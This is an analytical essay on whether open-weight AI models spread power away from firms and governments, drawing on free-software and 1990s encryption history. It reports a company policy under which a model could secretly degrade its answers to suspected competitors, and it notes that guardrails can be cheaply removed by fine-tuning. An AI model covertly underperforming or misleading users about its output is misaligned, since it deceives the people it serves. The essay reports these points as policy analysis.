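# The case that open-weight AI models protect citizens against state and corporate power

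## The argument and the seven claims it depends on

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model, run it on their own machines and alter it. With the best-known AI services, the model stays on a company's computers and people send it requests over the internet. Since 2023, some programmers, campaigners, researchers and companies have argued that this difference matters for political freedom as well as for business. They say downloadable models stop a few firms from monopolising AI, let citizens match the institutions they deal with, and make it harder for a government to take control of the technology. George Orwell made a similar argument about weapons in 1945, writing that costly, complicated ones favour despotism while cheap, simple ones give ordinary people a chance.

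### What a person gets by downloading a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. To train a model, its developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

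Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of suitable chips and feeding in a request, after which the network computes a reply piece by piece. The chips and running time needed to train and run models are usually called compute. One reply takes almost no compute compared with training, but every request uses some, and the amount has grown because recent models generate long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Two people with identical weights but unequal compute have unequal tools, since the one with more can let the model reason for longer on each problem or run a thousand copies at once.

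Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights and changes how the model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers use similar methods to install guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse some requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and does not require the stronger model's weights. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who distilled highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

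A hosted model stays on the machines of its developer or a cloud company. Every request passes through those machines, so the company can record or filter requests, change the model, raise the price or close a user's account. AI products also include software around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. A person who downloads a model's weights gets none of that software, and so loses some convenience as well as the filters.

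Advocates often write "open source" when they mean open weights. A fully open model comes with its training code and either its data or enough information about the data to rebuild it. Many open-weight models come with much less, so people can use and change them but cannot reconstruct them or check what went into them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the closed models.

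### How the advocates reason

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is the most detailed early statement of the argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and perhaps licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argues that these models are general-purpose, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that they will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and give them a narrow service instead.

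The company's staff still have the whole model. They can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build its successor, so being ahead helps them get further ahead. Everyone else who wants power now has a reason to train their own model, which Howard estimates would cost about $100 million, or to get the weights by bribery, blackmail or theft. Howard expects the result to be a society of "haves", among them big companies, governments and organised crime, and "have-nots" with only restricted access to AI. The licensing board, which would decide who may build the technology, could become the most powerful group in the world.

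Howard would instead let everyone have the weights and regulate what people do with models, through liability and through disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that most people will use the models to create and to protect. He is clear that his argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. If progress stalls, licensing is a nuisance that society can live with. The imbalance becomes intolerable only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

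Howard's argument also rests on a premise that now looks doubtful. In 2023 he thought that volunteers could train large models by pooling their gaming computers. Three years later the computer scientist Andy Konwinski put the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that could degrade a model's answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision belonged to it. At these prices, people outside the leading firms mostly cannot make their own frontier model, so they depend on somebody who can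 afford to train one and is willing to give it away.

Other advocates emphasize possession of the model. Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at the model developer Stability AI, warns of "digital feudalism" in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He pictures an economy in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must automate everything they do, yet "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". His most useful distinction is between promises and technical assurances. A hosted provider's promise of privacy or continued access is what Brooks calls a parchment guarantee, good for as long as the provider honours it. A customer who runs the model on its own hardware has a technical assurance, because the original developer never receives the data and cannot switch the model off.

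Scott Alexander makes the same point in terms of property. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written the month after more than a hundred companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, he calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. He thinks that if AI becomes central to the economy, this ownership could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". Alexander is an unusual source for this argument because he comes from the community that worries about AI catastrophe and describes himself as neutral. He also notes that people who hold open weights today can use the model but cannot improve on it in the way a laboratory can. By contrast, when OpenAI planned in 2016 to publish its work, people feared that anyone with the published methods could become a frontier laboratory.

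Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the most prominent corporate case. In a July 2024 essay, he presented open source as a way to keep power out of the hands of a few companies. AI safety critics replied, according to Time, that open releases had already led to deepfakes and could lead to worse. Zuckerberg's August 10, 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, turns his argument into a theory of safety. He argues that people have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could be benevolent to all of them. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power in which many people direct many AIs and check one another.

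He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now, when the parties' skills and resources often differ. He applies the same reasoning to business competition and computer security. A single owner of superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, every system would become more secure.

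The thought experiment supports wide access to AI, which does not require downloadable weights. Everyone could have the lawyer through an account with Meta, and most of the essay describes personal agents for billions of people on Meta's service, with open models in a supporting role. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. In Brooks's terms, that promise is parchment until outsiders can check how the mode works, and Axios' *Zuckerberg*, published the same day, noted that Meta's existing policies let the company train on nearly every interaction with its assistant. Access to the same lawyer would not make the parties equal either. Zuckerberg says that people who want more compute will pay for it through an auction, so a rich litigant could buy far more legal work than a poor one.

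Zuckerberg's answers on crime and tyranny are also in tension. On crime, he says that law enforcement and the military will have more compute than criminals and in some cases better models. He also wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets them. On tyranny, he says that superintelligence must mainly empower individuals. But a state strong enough to control crime this way is also a threat to citizens, and apart from private use he names little that would stop it from turning its advantage on them.

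In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, preferred "a security-focused open-source movement" to closed corporations, as Unchained reported. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) develops this position. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without handing more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that both parts are necessary. People who centralise for the sake of safety forget that the central authority is often the source of the danger. Decentralising without attending to defence may free people from the particular dictator they feared, but in a world that favours attackers they then face either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power.

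So Buterin thinks wide distribution protects people only alongside better cyber-defence, protection against pandemics and resistance to manipulation. He does not treat openness as an absolute. He accepts liability for developers and deployers and, as a stronger measure, would consider industrial chips that stop working unless international bodies approve their use every week. In an emergency, the world could then cut its available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. He also thinks the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway.

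Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) is often cited alongside these sources, and its 1,821 signatures include those of Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and Meta's Yann LeCun. It supports the power argument less than readers might expect from those names. The signatories warn that hasty regulation can concentrate power in ways that hurt competition. But they mainly argue that public scrutiny makes technology safer and helps regulators, and they say they disagree about how developers should release open models.

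### Protection against whom

These writers have different adversaries in mind, and the argument changes with the adversary.

Brooks, Konwinski and Alexander mostly defend the version of the argument about protection against firms. A company controls its customers through prices, terms of use, refusals, monitoring and the power to close accounts. Running a working copy on the customer's own machine removes all of these controls at once, which makes this version the most straightforward. It also requires the least capable model, since a business that can fall back on a somewhat weaker model already has bargaining power.

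Protection against one's own government requires much more. A government can restrict a hosted model by giving orders to one company, but to restrict a downloaded model it would have to find and act against everyone who holds a copy. It can still outlaw possession, restrict chip sales or pressure the websites that distribute weights. It can also download the same model and run it on far more hardware, including for surveillance. Open weights therefore make it harder for a government to take AI away from citizens, but advocates need a further argument to show that they make citizens a match for the state.

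Open models usually protect a state, a public agency or a company against a foreign government, and protect citizens only through them. A country that runs its own copy of an American or Chinese model need not fear that Washington or Beijing will cut it off, but it may still worry about what the developer trained into the weights. Zuckerberg wants American open models to spread because he thinks the leading systems should "encode our values". That appeals to Americans, but it gives a country trying to escape American influence a reason to be careful. Brooks answers that outsiders can at least examine an open model for propaganda or hidden flaws before they use it.

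### The seven claims

Underneath the different versions lies one chain of reasoning with seven links.

1. Stakes claim: capable AI gives those who hold it power over those who do not. If this is false, concentration in AI is an ordinary market problem, of the sort that Howard says society could live with.

2. Withdrawal claim: a developer or a government can refuse, watch, price or cut off access to a hosted model. If hosted access were as secure as ownership, renting would do, and Zuckerberg's personal agents would be protection enough.

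3. Independence claim: a downloaded copy is free of that control. It fails if licence terms, rented servers, a need for updates or habits trained into the weights leave the developer or a government with a hold on the user. The user has then exchanged one dependence for another.

4. Reach claim: citizens, or groups acting for them, can run and adapt the copy. If only large companies have the hardware and the staff, open weights spread power from some firms to other firms. That may be good for competition, but it does little for the citizen, except through whatever universities, charities, small businesses or local authorities can do on the citizen's behalf.

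5. Parity claim: what citizens can run is good enough, and they can run enough of it, to matter against institutions. Alexander puts the lag at about six months. How much that costs depends on the task and on the speed of progress, because six months behind is a wider gap when models improve quickly. If the claim is false, people have an AI of their own and still lose to whoever has the better one, or the same one in greater quantity.

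6. Balance claim: wide access helps citizens more than it helps the states, firms and criminals who get the same weights. If it is false, open release can leave the strong further ahead than before, or arm enough attackers that frightened voters welcome a crackdown. Alexander expects something like this. He predicts that criminals will use open models for large-scale hacking and that governments will then ban them.

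7. Supply claim: somebody will keep releasing capable weights. If releases stop, existing copies go on working, but they fall further behind the frontier every month and the protection wears away. Brooks concedes the difficulty. Frontier training may be affordable only for a few rich firms, and those who give the results away without a direct return may do so "only for a time".

The argument needs all seven claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all seven would be true only about 21% of the time. That figure overstates the problem in one respect, because most of the claims can be partly true, and citizens would then still get some protection. For example, a model that only universities and newspapers can run would help protect the people who rely on those institutions.

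The claims are not independent, which weakens the argument more than the multiplication suggests. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), the Berkeley computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez treat the fear of misuse and the fear of concentrated power as both legitimate. They argue that an open model at the frontier would be a counterweight to the leading laboratories, but governments are unlikely to permit it because nobody can enforce safeguards on it after release. A weaker open model avoids the safety problem but leaves power as concentrated as before. Whatever makes the parity claim more plausible therefore tends to make the balance and supply claims less plausible. An advocate needs a middle range in which models are strong enough to counter the leading laboratories and safe enough that developers will release them and governments will allow it. Whether such a range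 exists, and how long it lasts, depends on the particular models and dates.

Most critics of open weights accept the stakes claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed its controls because it expected dangerous capabilities. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development. Aguirre doubts that Meta or anyone else could control something so much more capable than people, which if anything puts the stakes higher than Zuckerberg does. Some people are more skeptical. The software writer Jeremy Daly, for example, distrusts Zuckerberg's habit of presenting a possible future as an imminent one. But such skeptics are a minority in this dispute, and the disagreement is over the other six claims, so showing again that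 AI is powerful does not advance the case for open weights.

### The comparison with other remedies

Even if all seven claims hold, they show only that open weights protect people to some degree. To justify accepting the risks of release, the argument must also show that open weights protect people better than the alternatives do, or add something the alternatives cannot. Competition law, for example, could break up or restrain dominant firms. Governments could fund public access to AI, as they fund libraries. Competition among hosted services could also limit each company's power, because a customer refused by one could go to another.

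Zuckerberg presents a choice between centralising AI and distributing it to everyone. Daly calls this a false choice that leaves out audits, liability, enforcement of existing privacy law and public research, among other things. Some of the people most worried about concentration agree that openness alone is not enough. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and asks for a research commons with enough public and philanthropic money to work at the frontier. Asawa and Gonzalez want a middle course between secrecy and unrestricted release, with public-interest institutions where independent researchers could study the internals of frontier models without the laboratories deciding who gets access. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that has long campaigned against Meta, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is vital to preventing a future ruled by oligarchs. But its senior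 policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would gain if everybody used Meta's models, open or not, and that he hopes for as much competition as possible.

How well the alternatives compare with open weights depends on the adversary. Against a single overbearing firm, rival hosted services and competition law do much of what open weights do, without giving criminals the weights. Against a foreign government, a country with its own hosted service has some protection, though few countries can afford to build a frontier model for it. The alternatives are weakest against one's own government, because it enforces the competition law, funds the public service and can give orders to every company that hosts a model within its borders. Alexander says there are other ways to reach an advanced-AI future as free yeomen, but that they are "fewer and harder". He does not name them,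 and it is not easy to think of any that work against one's own government without its consent.

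## Free software: did open code spread power?

Advocates of open-weight models often cite free software as a precedent. If free code made people less dependent on powerful institutions, free weights might do the same. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) examine the best-known version of this comparison, Zuckerberg's likening of Meta's Llama models to Linux. Linux is a free operating system, the software that runs a computer's other programs, and it replaced many closed ones. The political idea behind free software is older than Linux and began with a dispute over who could use a computer.

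### From the hacker ethic to the four freedoms

Around 1960, a dozen or so young programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered around an early computer called the TX-0. They called themselves hackers, a word that did not yet suggest crime. The journalist Steven Levy wrote down their unspoken rules in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984) and named them the hacker ethic. Under these rules, access to computers should be unlimited, information should be free, and people should "mistrust authority" and promote decentralisation.

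The authority the hackers had in mind was mostly IBM. Staff ran users' punched cards in batches on MIT's IBM machines, and ropes kept outsiders away from the equipment. But almost anyone could wander in and use the TX-0. One hacker, Bob Wagner, spent two or three months writing 3,000 lines of code to make it work like a calculator that cost a thousandth as much as the computer. The hackers didn't need to own a computer to do any of this. As Levy tells it, they had power once they sat down at a million-dollar console, and they could sit there only as long as the university allowed it.

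Richard Stallman arrived at MIT's AI laboratory in 1971. O'Reilly's *The Last of the True Hackers*, an appendix to Levy's book, describes his deep affinity for the hacker ethic. Programmers at the lab shared source code, the text people write and edit before a computer translates it into runnable form. The sharing stopped in the early 1980s. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman recalls that a company called Symbolics hired away nearly all the lab's hackers in 1981, and that administrators chose a proprietary operating system for the lab's next machine. Users of the newer computers of the time had to sign a nondisclosure agreement even to get a runnable copy of the operating system. Because of such an agreement, somebody had already refused to give Stallman the source code for the lab's printer software, which lacked features he wanted.

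In January 1984 Richard Stallman left his job at MIT so that the university could not claim to own his work, and began writing GNU, a free operating system compatible with the widely used commercial system Unix. By "free" he meant liberty, and he did not object to selling copies. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms, numbered from zero.

Freedom 0 lets people run a program for any purpose, without having to get the owner's approval or report what they do. Freedom 1 lets them study and change the program, which addresses the printer problem. *The GNU Manifesto* (Stallman, 1985) promised that users would no longer be "at the mercy of" whichever company owned the source code, because they could change it themselves or hire anyone to do so. Freedom 2 lets them pass on copies, so no one has to promise not to help a neighbour. Freedom 3 lets them pass on modified copies.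 This freedom matters most to people who cannot program, because it lets them use other people's repairs.

The developer must also be unable to revoke these permissions from a user who has done nothing wrong. But freedom 0 means only that nobody stops people from running the program. It doesn't guarantee that the program will work on their computer, and this limit becomes important with large AI models.

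Stallman then had to stop companies from making free code proprietary. Programmers at MIT had released the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, under a licence that let anyone do anything with it. Computer companies added it to their proprietary versions of Unix and gave customers only the runnable form, under the usual nondisclosure agreement. Stallman points out that X was free software under MIT's terms, but most people who used it had a proprietary copy.

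His solution, copyleft, uses copyright law against its normal purpose. The author keeps the copyright and gives everyone permission to run, copy, change and redistribute the program, as long as they add no restrictions of their own. Companies can sell copylefted software, but anyone who distributes a modified version, or a larger program that incorporates the code, must pass on the same freedoms.

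Copyleft protects users against the owners of software, but does much less to protect them against governments. The GNU Project accepts that export controls and sanctions can limit where people send copies, and that developers cannot override them. It asks only that licences not make obeying such rules a condition of use. In the 1990s, programmers known as cypherpunks used encryption to challenge the state directly.

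### Independence for users, dominance for Google

Free software delivered much of the independence Stallman wanted. In July 2026, W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026) reported that Linux ran 61.7% of the websites whose operating system it could identify, and the wider Unix family ran 91.9%. A small firm that runs its website on Linux can move to another hosting company without changing its software, and no vendor can raise the price of Linux or withdraw it. In 1998 other programmers coined the term "open source" for nearly the same software, without adopting Stallman's ethics. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, credits open source with adding trillions to the global economy.

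NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, observes that the few companies now dominating the technology industry rose in an era that embraced open source. Stallman had partly predicted this. He told businesses that GNU would take operating systems out of competition and that they would compete in other areas instead. They went on to compete in user data, app stores, and data centers, where a lead was much harder to copy.

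Android is the clearest example. Google bought the system's original developer in 2005 and publishes each new version's source code, so anyone can download it and make a variant, called a fork. The published code covers a phone's basic functions but not Google's own apps or its app shop, the Play Store. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), which described Google's conduct and announced a fine for it, the Play Store accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices outside China.

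A phone maker could use Android without Google's permission, but it needed that permission to include the Play Store, which manufacturers told the European Commission was a "must-have". To get it, they had to pre-install Google's search app and Chrome browser, and promise not to sell any device running a fork (a modified version of Android) that Google had not approved. A manufacturer that sold even one model running Fire OS, Amazon's fork, would therefore have lost the Play Store on all its others. The Commission found that this stopped a number of large manufacturers from developing and selling Fire OS devices. Outside China, Google had more than 95% of the market for mobile operating systems that manufacturers could license.

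These contracts protected Google's search advertising, its main source of revenue. In 2016, Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who bought Windows phones may have already preferred Microsoft's products, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of pre-installation. European judges still accepted that users tend to stay with what is already on the phone, and that Google had not shown that preference or quality alone explained their behaviour.

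The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. A lower court reduced this to €4.125 billion in 2022, after rejecting the part of the case about payments to manufacturers and network operators. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's last appeal in *Google Android* (2026) and upheld the finding that the restrictions on forks had strengthened Google's dominance. The conduct that the Commission condemned had begun fifteen years earlier.

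Android's code is open, as the X Window System's was, but the average buyer outside China gets a phone that Google largely controls. Unlike with X, copyleft would not have prevented this, because it extends only to code combined into one program, and the Play Store is a separate program that Google tied to the phone by contract.

Google can also tighten its control without changing the licence. In August 2025 it announced that it would require developers of Android apps to register. *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading*, a post on the forum of the independent app shop F-Droid, reproduces Google's notice, which gives a start date of September 2026 in certain regions. The rule applies to devices that Google certifies and exempts apps installed through a programmers' tool. F-Droid said the change would end the project as it then existed,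 according to It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer*. Google says registration makes it harder for repeat offenders to spread malware and scams.

Judging by market share, opening the code does not seem to have spread control of phones. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives Android 74% of worldwide smartphone sales, Apple's iOS 21% and HarmonyOS, from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, 5%. Apple keeps iOS closed, but built its foundations from open-source code. So about 95% of new phones run systems that Google or Apple developed with the help of code anyone could copy.

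China is a partial exception. Google does not offer the Play Store there, and manufacturers supply their own app stores, yet Android still has 60% of sales. Chinese companies used the open code to do without Google, but their customers now rely on domestic manufacturers that answer to the Chinese government.

Linux is also the standard operating system in cloud computing, and anyone can install it, but few companies can build data centres around the world. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure that quarter.

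Open code is not to blame for all this concentration. IBM dominated computing with closed systems, and Google might have dominated phones with a closed Android. But the precedent does undermine the assumption that open code is enough to disperse power. In Europe, competition law had to protect the manufacturers' right to use a fork of Android. That protection also depended on open code, because an order to stop blocking forks would achieve little if manufacturers had no code to fork.

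### How far models resemble code

Open-weight models, like free software, are hard to take back because copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot recall the copies that people already have. Anyone can also fork a model, in the sense of altering their own copy. Nobel and colleagues say that a determined person can dismantle a model's guardrails for less than $200.

Nobel and colleagues think calling open-weight models "open" overstates what people can do with them. When Apple built its operating systems on other people's open code, it had the source and could change the design however it liked. Someone with only Llama 2's weights could adjust its behaviour but could not have built Llama 3 from it, because Meta kept the training data private. Whenever Meta released a better model, people who had customised the old one would have to repeat the work on the new one or keep using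 the weaker model.

The GNU Project defines source code as the form of a program that people prefer to work on when they change it. A compiled program, the translated version that the computer runs, is a poor form for making changes. Weights partly meet the definition, because developers also fine-tune a model by adjusting its weights. But someone who wants to redesign the model, or find out where a bias came from, needs the data and the training code. Nobel and colleagues compare doing this from the weights alone to working out a recipe from a finished cake. For these purposes, weights are much more like a compiled program than like source code. There is a separate dispute over how much else a developer must publish before a model should be called "open source".

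Publishing the data would still not let volunteers rebuild a frontier model. Stallman explained that volunteers could rebuild Unix because it consisted of hundreds of small, separately documented programs that fitted together in fixed ways. One person could write a replacement for one program in spare time, and it would work with the rest. He added that most projects do not divide so neatly. Training a large model is one long computation in which each adjustment builds on the ones before, so volunteers cannot split it into small, useful tasks as they can with work on Linux. It also costs far more than they could raise.

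The difference also affects who maintains the software. Intel and AMD both maintain the parts of Linux that support their chips, which benefits other users. If either stopped, the other contributors could carry on. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no dependable equivalent, because an outsider cannot predict how a change to the weights will affect everything else the model does. The next version has to come from the original developer. Linux is therefore weak evidence for the supply claim, that somebody will keep releasing capable weights, because it has many contributors who each need it to work, while a family of open models usually has one company paying for it.

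Linux also costs little more than electricity to run once it is on a computer, whereas an organisation without the chips for a large model has to rent them. NTIA quotes the American Civil Liberties Union and allied groups, who said that open models would bring competition only if somebody could host them at the necessary scale. They added that no rule obliged the big cloud companies to host them. A user who no longer depends on the model's developer can therefore end up dependent on Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

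NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on the market for the most advanced models, though they could make the market for products built on those models more competitive. It also warned that they might create an impression of more competition than exists. Something similar happened with open code, which let many firms build websites and apps while a few controlled the app stores and data centres.

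### Computers shrank, but AI models have grown

Free software benefited from a trend in hardware that AI may not repeat. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, describes the problem in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). In the 1960s, computers were large machines from companies such as IBM, and much of the left saw them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian "hardware hackers" thought computers could free people if they became small and cheap. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

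Barak writes that AI systems are also large, expensive and increasingly military, but that they are getting bigger. Developers get better models by using more compute and data, an observed pattern known as scaling laws. He worries that the few who can afford such systems will capture all the economic value the systems produce.

Barak argues that scaling does not settle who holds power. People, institutions and legislators can decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual autonomy, and he wants no single company, government or AI to be in charge. He is right that societies have this choice, but he concedes the main difference from the hardware hackers, who were helped by falling prices and did not need a legislature to agree with them. Barak is asking societies to choose decentralisation when the economics of the largest models favour the opposite, and he does not explain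 how they would do it.

Personal computers suggest a better reply. The Apple II was far weaker than the mainframes of its day, and large organisations went on buying mainframes. It mattered because it was good enough for people to write, calculate and keep records without asking anyone for machine time. By this standard, the thing to measure is the size of the smallest AI model that can do a particular job, not the size of the biggest model. That smallest size has fallen even as the biggest models have grown, partly because of distillation.

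The reply works well for jobs with a fixed standard. Someone who wants to translate a letter or understand a tenancy agreement needs a model that can do it, and loses nothing if the landlord has a better one. If tenant and landlord end up in court, the difference between their models matters. The personal computer is a less encouraging precedent for such contests, because it made households more capable without making them a match for companies that could buy thousands of machines and hire people to program them.

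The TX-0's users shared a large computer that none of them could have bought. A university, library system or cooperative could likewise run a big open model for its members. The risk is that members would depend on their host, just as sharing at Stallman's lab depended on the staff who stayed and the administrators who chose the next machine. Members would be better placed than the lab's users in one respect, because they could take the same model elsewhere if the host changed its policy, as long as they found someone else with the chips to run it.

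## The fight over encryption in the 1990s

Free software reduced companies' control over their customers but mostly didn't challenge governments. The cypherpunks did, and advocates of open weights cite their success more than any other precedent. In 1991 the United States listed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. By 2000 people had to do little more than email the government to post encryption code online for the whole world.

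### The cypherpunks and PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a long number, can read it. Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious work on it, and two people who wanted to exchange secrets first had to find a safe way to share a key. Academic researchers then invented public-key cryptography, which let strangers write to each other in secret. Each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it.

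Timothy May, a physicist who had retired early from Intel, predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) that encryption would let people trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal identity, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate. He expected states to resist by citing drug dealers, tax evaders and national security. He wrote that many of these concerns would be valid, and that people might even buy assassinations on anonymous markets, but that none of this would stop the technology from spreading.

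According to the book chapter *crypto anarchy*, May read the manifesto aloud in September 1992 at the cypherpunks' first meeting, in Eric Hughes's apartment. Hughes, a mathematician, made a milder case in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). He defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself, and argued that neither governments nor companies would grant it out of kindness. Cypherpunks would therefore write the software themselves and give it away, because nobody could shut down a widely dispersed system. Advocates of open weights have borrowed this argument for giving software away. They have also inherited the group's disagreement about whom to oppose. May told newcomers that some members only wanted privacy, while others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

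By then Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, had done what Hughes recommended. In 1991 a bill in the US Senate called on communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Zimmermann hurried to finish an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, and gave it away that June. PGP creates a random key for each message, scrambles the message with it, and locks that key with the recipient's public key. Friends put the program on the internet, and copies soon turned up abroad.

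In 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. While prosecutors considered charges, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally ship overseas because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed pages of a newer version and turned them into a working program. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or recalling any copies of PGP, but Zimmermann had been under threat of prison for almost three years.

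### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House tried a different approach, proposing that manufacturers build telephones around the Clipper chip, which used a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency. Callers would get strong encryption, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's master key, and police with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves.

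To make this work, the chip sent a block of data with each call. It contained the call's key, in a form that only the holder of the master key could open. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had checked that the block was genuine, using a checksum of only 16 bits.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the weakness in 1994. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. On Blaze's equipment this took about 42 minutes on average, too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for email. The receiving chip then accepted the message, but police who intercepted it would find no usable key in the block. The attack left the cipher itself intact, so a criminal could still use the government's own strong encryption.

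Clipper would probably have failed even without Blaze. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and foreign customers had no reason to want a device whose keys the US government held. But the government did better where it could give orders to a few companies. In the same year as Blaze's discovery, Congress passed a law that made telephone companies build wiretapping access into their networks.

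### Code as speech

Two lawsuits challenged the export rules as censorship. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing system violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it let officials stop publication in advance, with almost unlimited discretion and too few safeguards.

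This ruling has no force as precedent, though people often quote it as if it had settled the matter. The court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. In 2003, a district judge dismissed the rest of the case after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. Even the original majority limited its reasoning to source code and said that not all software is expressive.

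Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export controls on encryption because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, a ruling that still binds federal courts in four states. The court added that the government can regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed, and never decided whether the controls had been lawful.

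Treating code as speech can give it little protection. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

These rulings would be hard to extend to weights. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody learns anything by reading billions of weights, which in this respect resemble a compiled program. The best argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them to share results, and that others study, test and alter them in ways no written description would allow. A court that accepted this argument could still uphold a restriction aimed at what a model can do, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program.

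The First Amendment argument is probably most useful against a badly designed licensing system. If officials could block publication for vague reasons and take as long as they liked, developers could cite the reasoning in Bernstein's case. A law with measurable thresholds, deadlines and quick access to a judge would be harder to overturn. Foreign developers outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. Current proposals to restrict Chinese models could test how far that right extends. These protections would not help citizens of other countries.

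### What citizens won

The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in two steps. In late 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let people post source code freely once they had notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries were still banned.

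The lawsuits helped, and so did PGP, which had made the controls look futile. But the cypherpunks also had rich allies. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that could offer stronger encryption, and banks and shops needed encryption to do business online. It is hard to say how far the campaigners would have got if industry had opposed them.

Strong encryption then became common, though few people got it in the way Hughes had imagined. For *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve volunteers 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email using PGP. Four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. Most people had to wait for companies to encrypt their messages for them. In 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all of its billion users, so that even the company could not read their messages.

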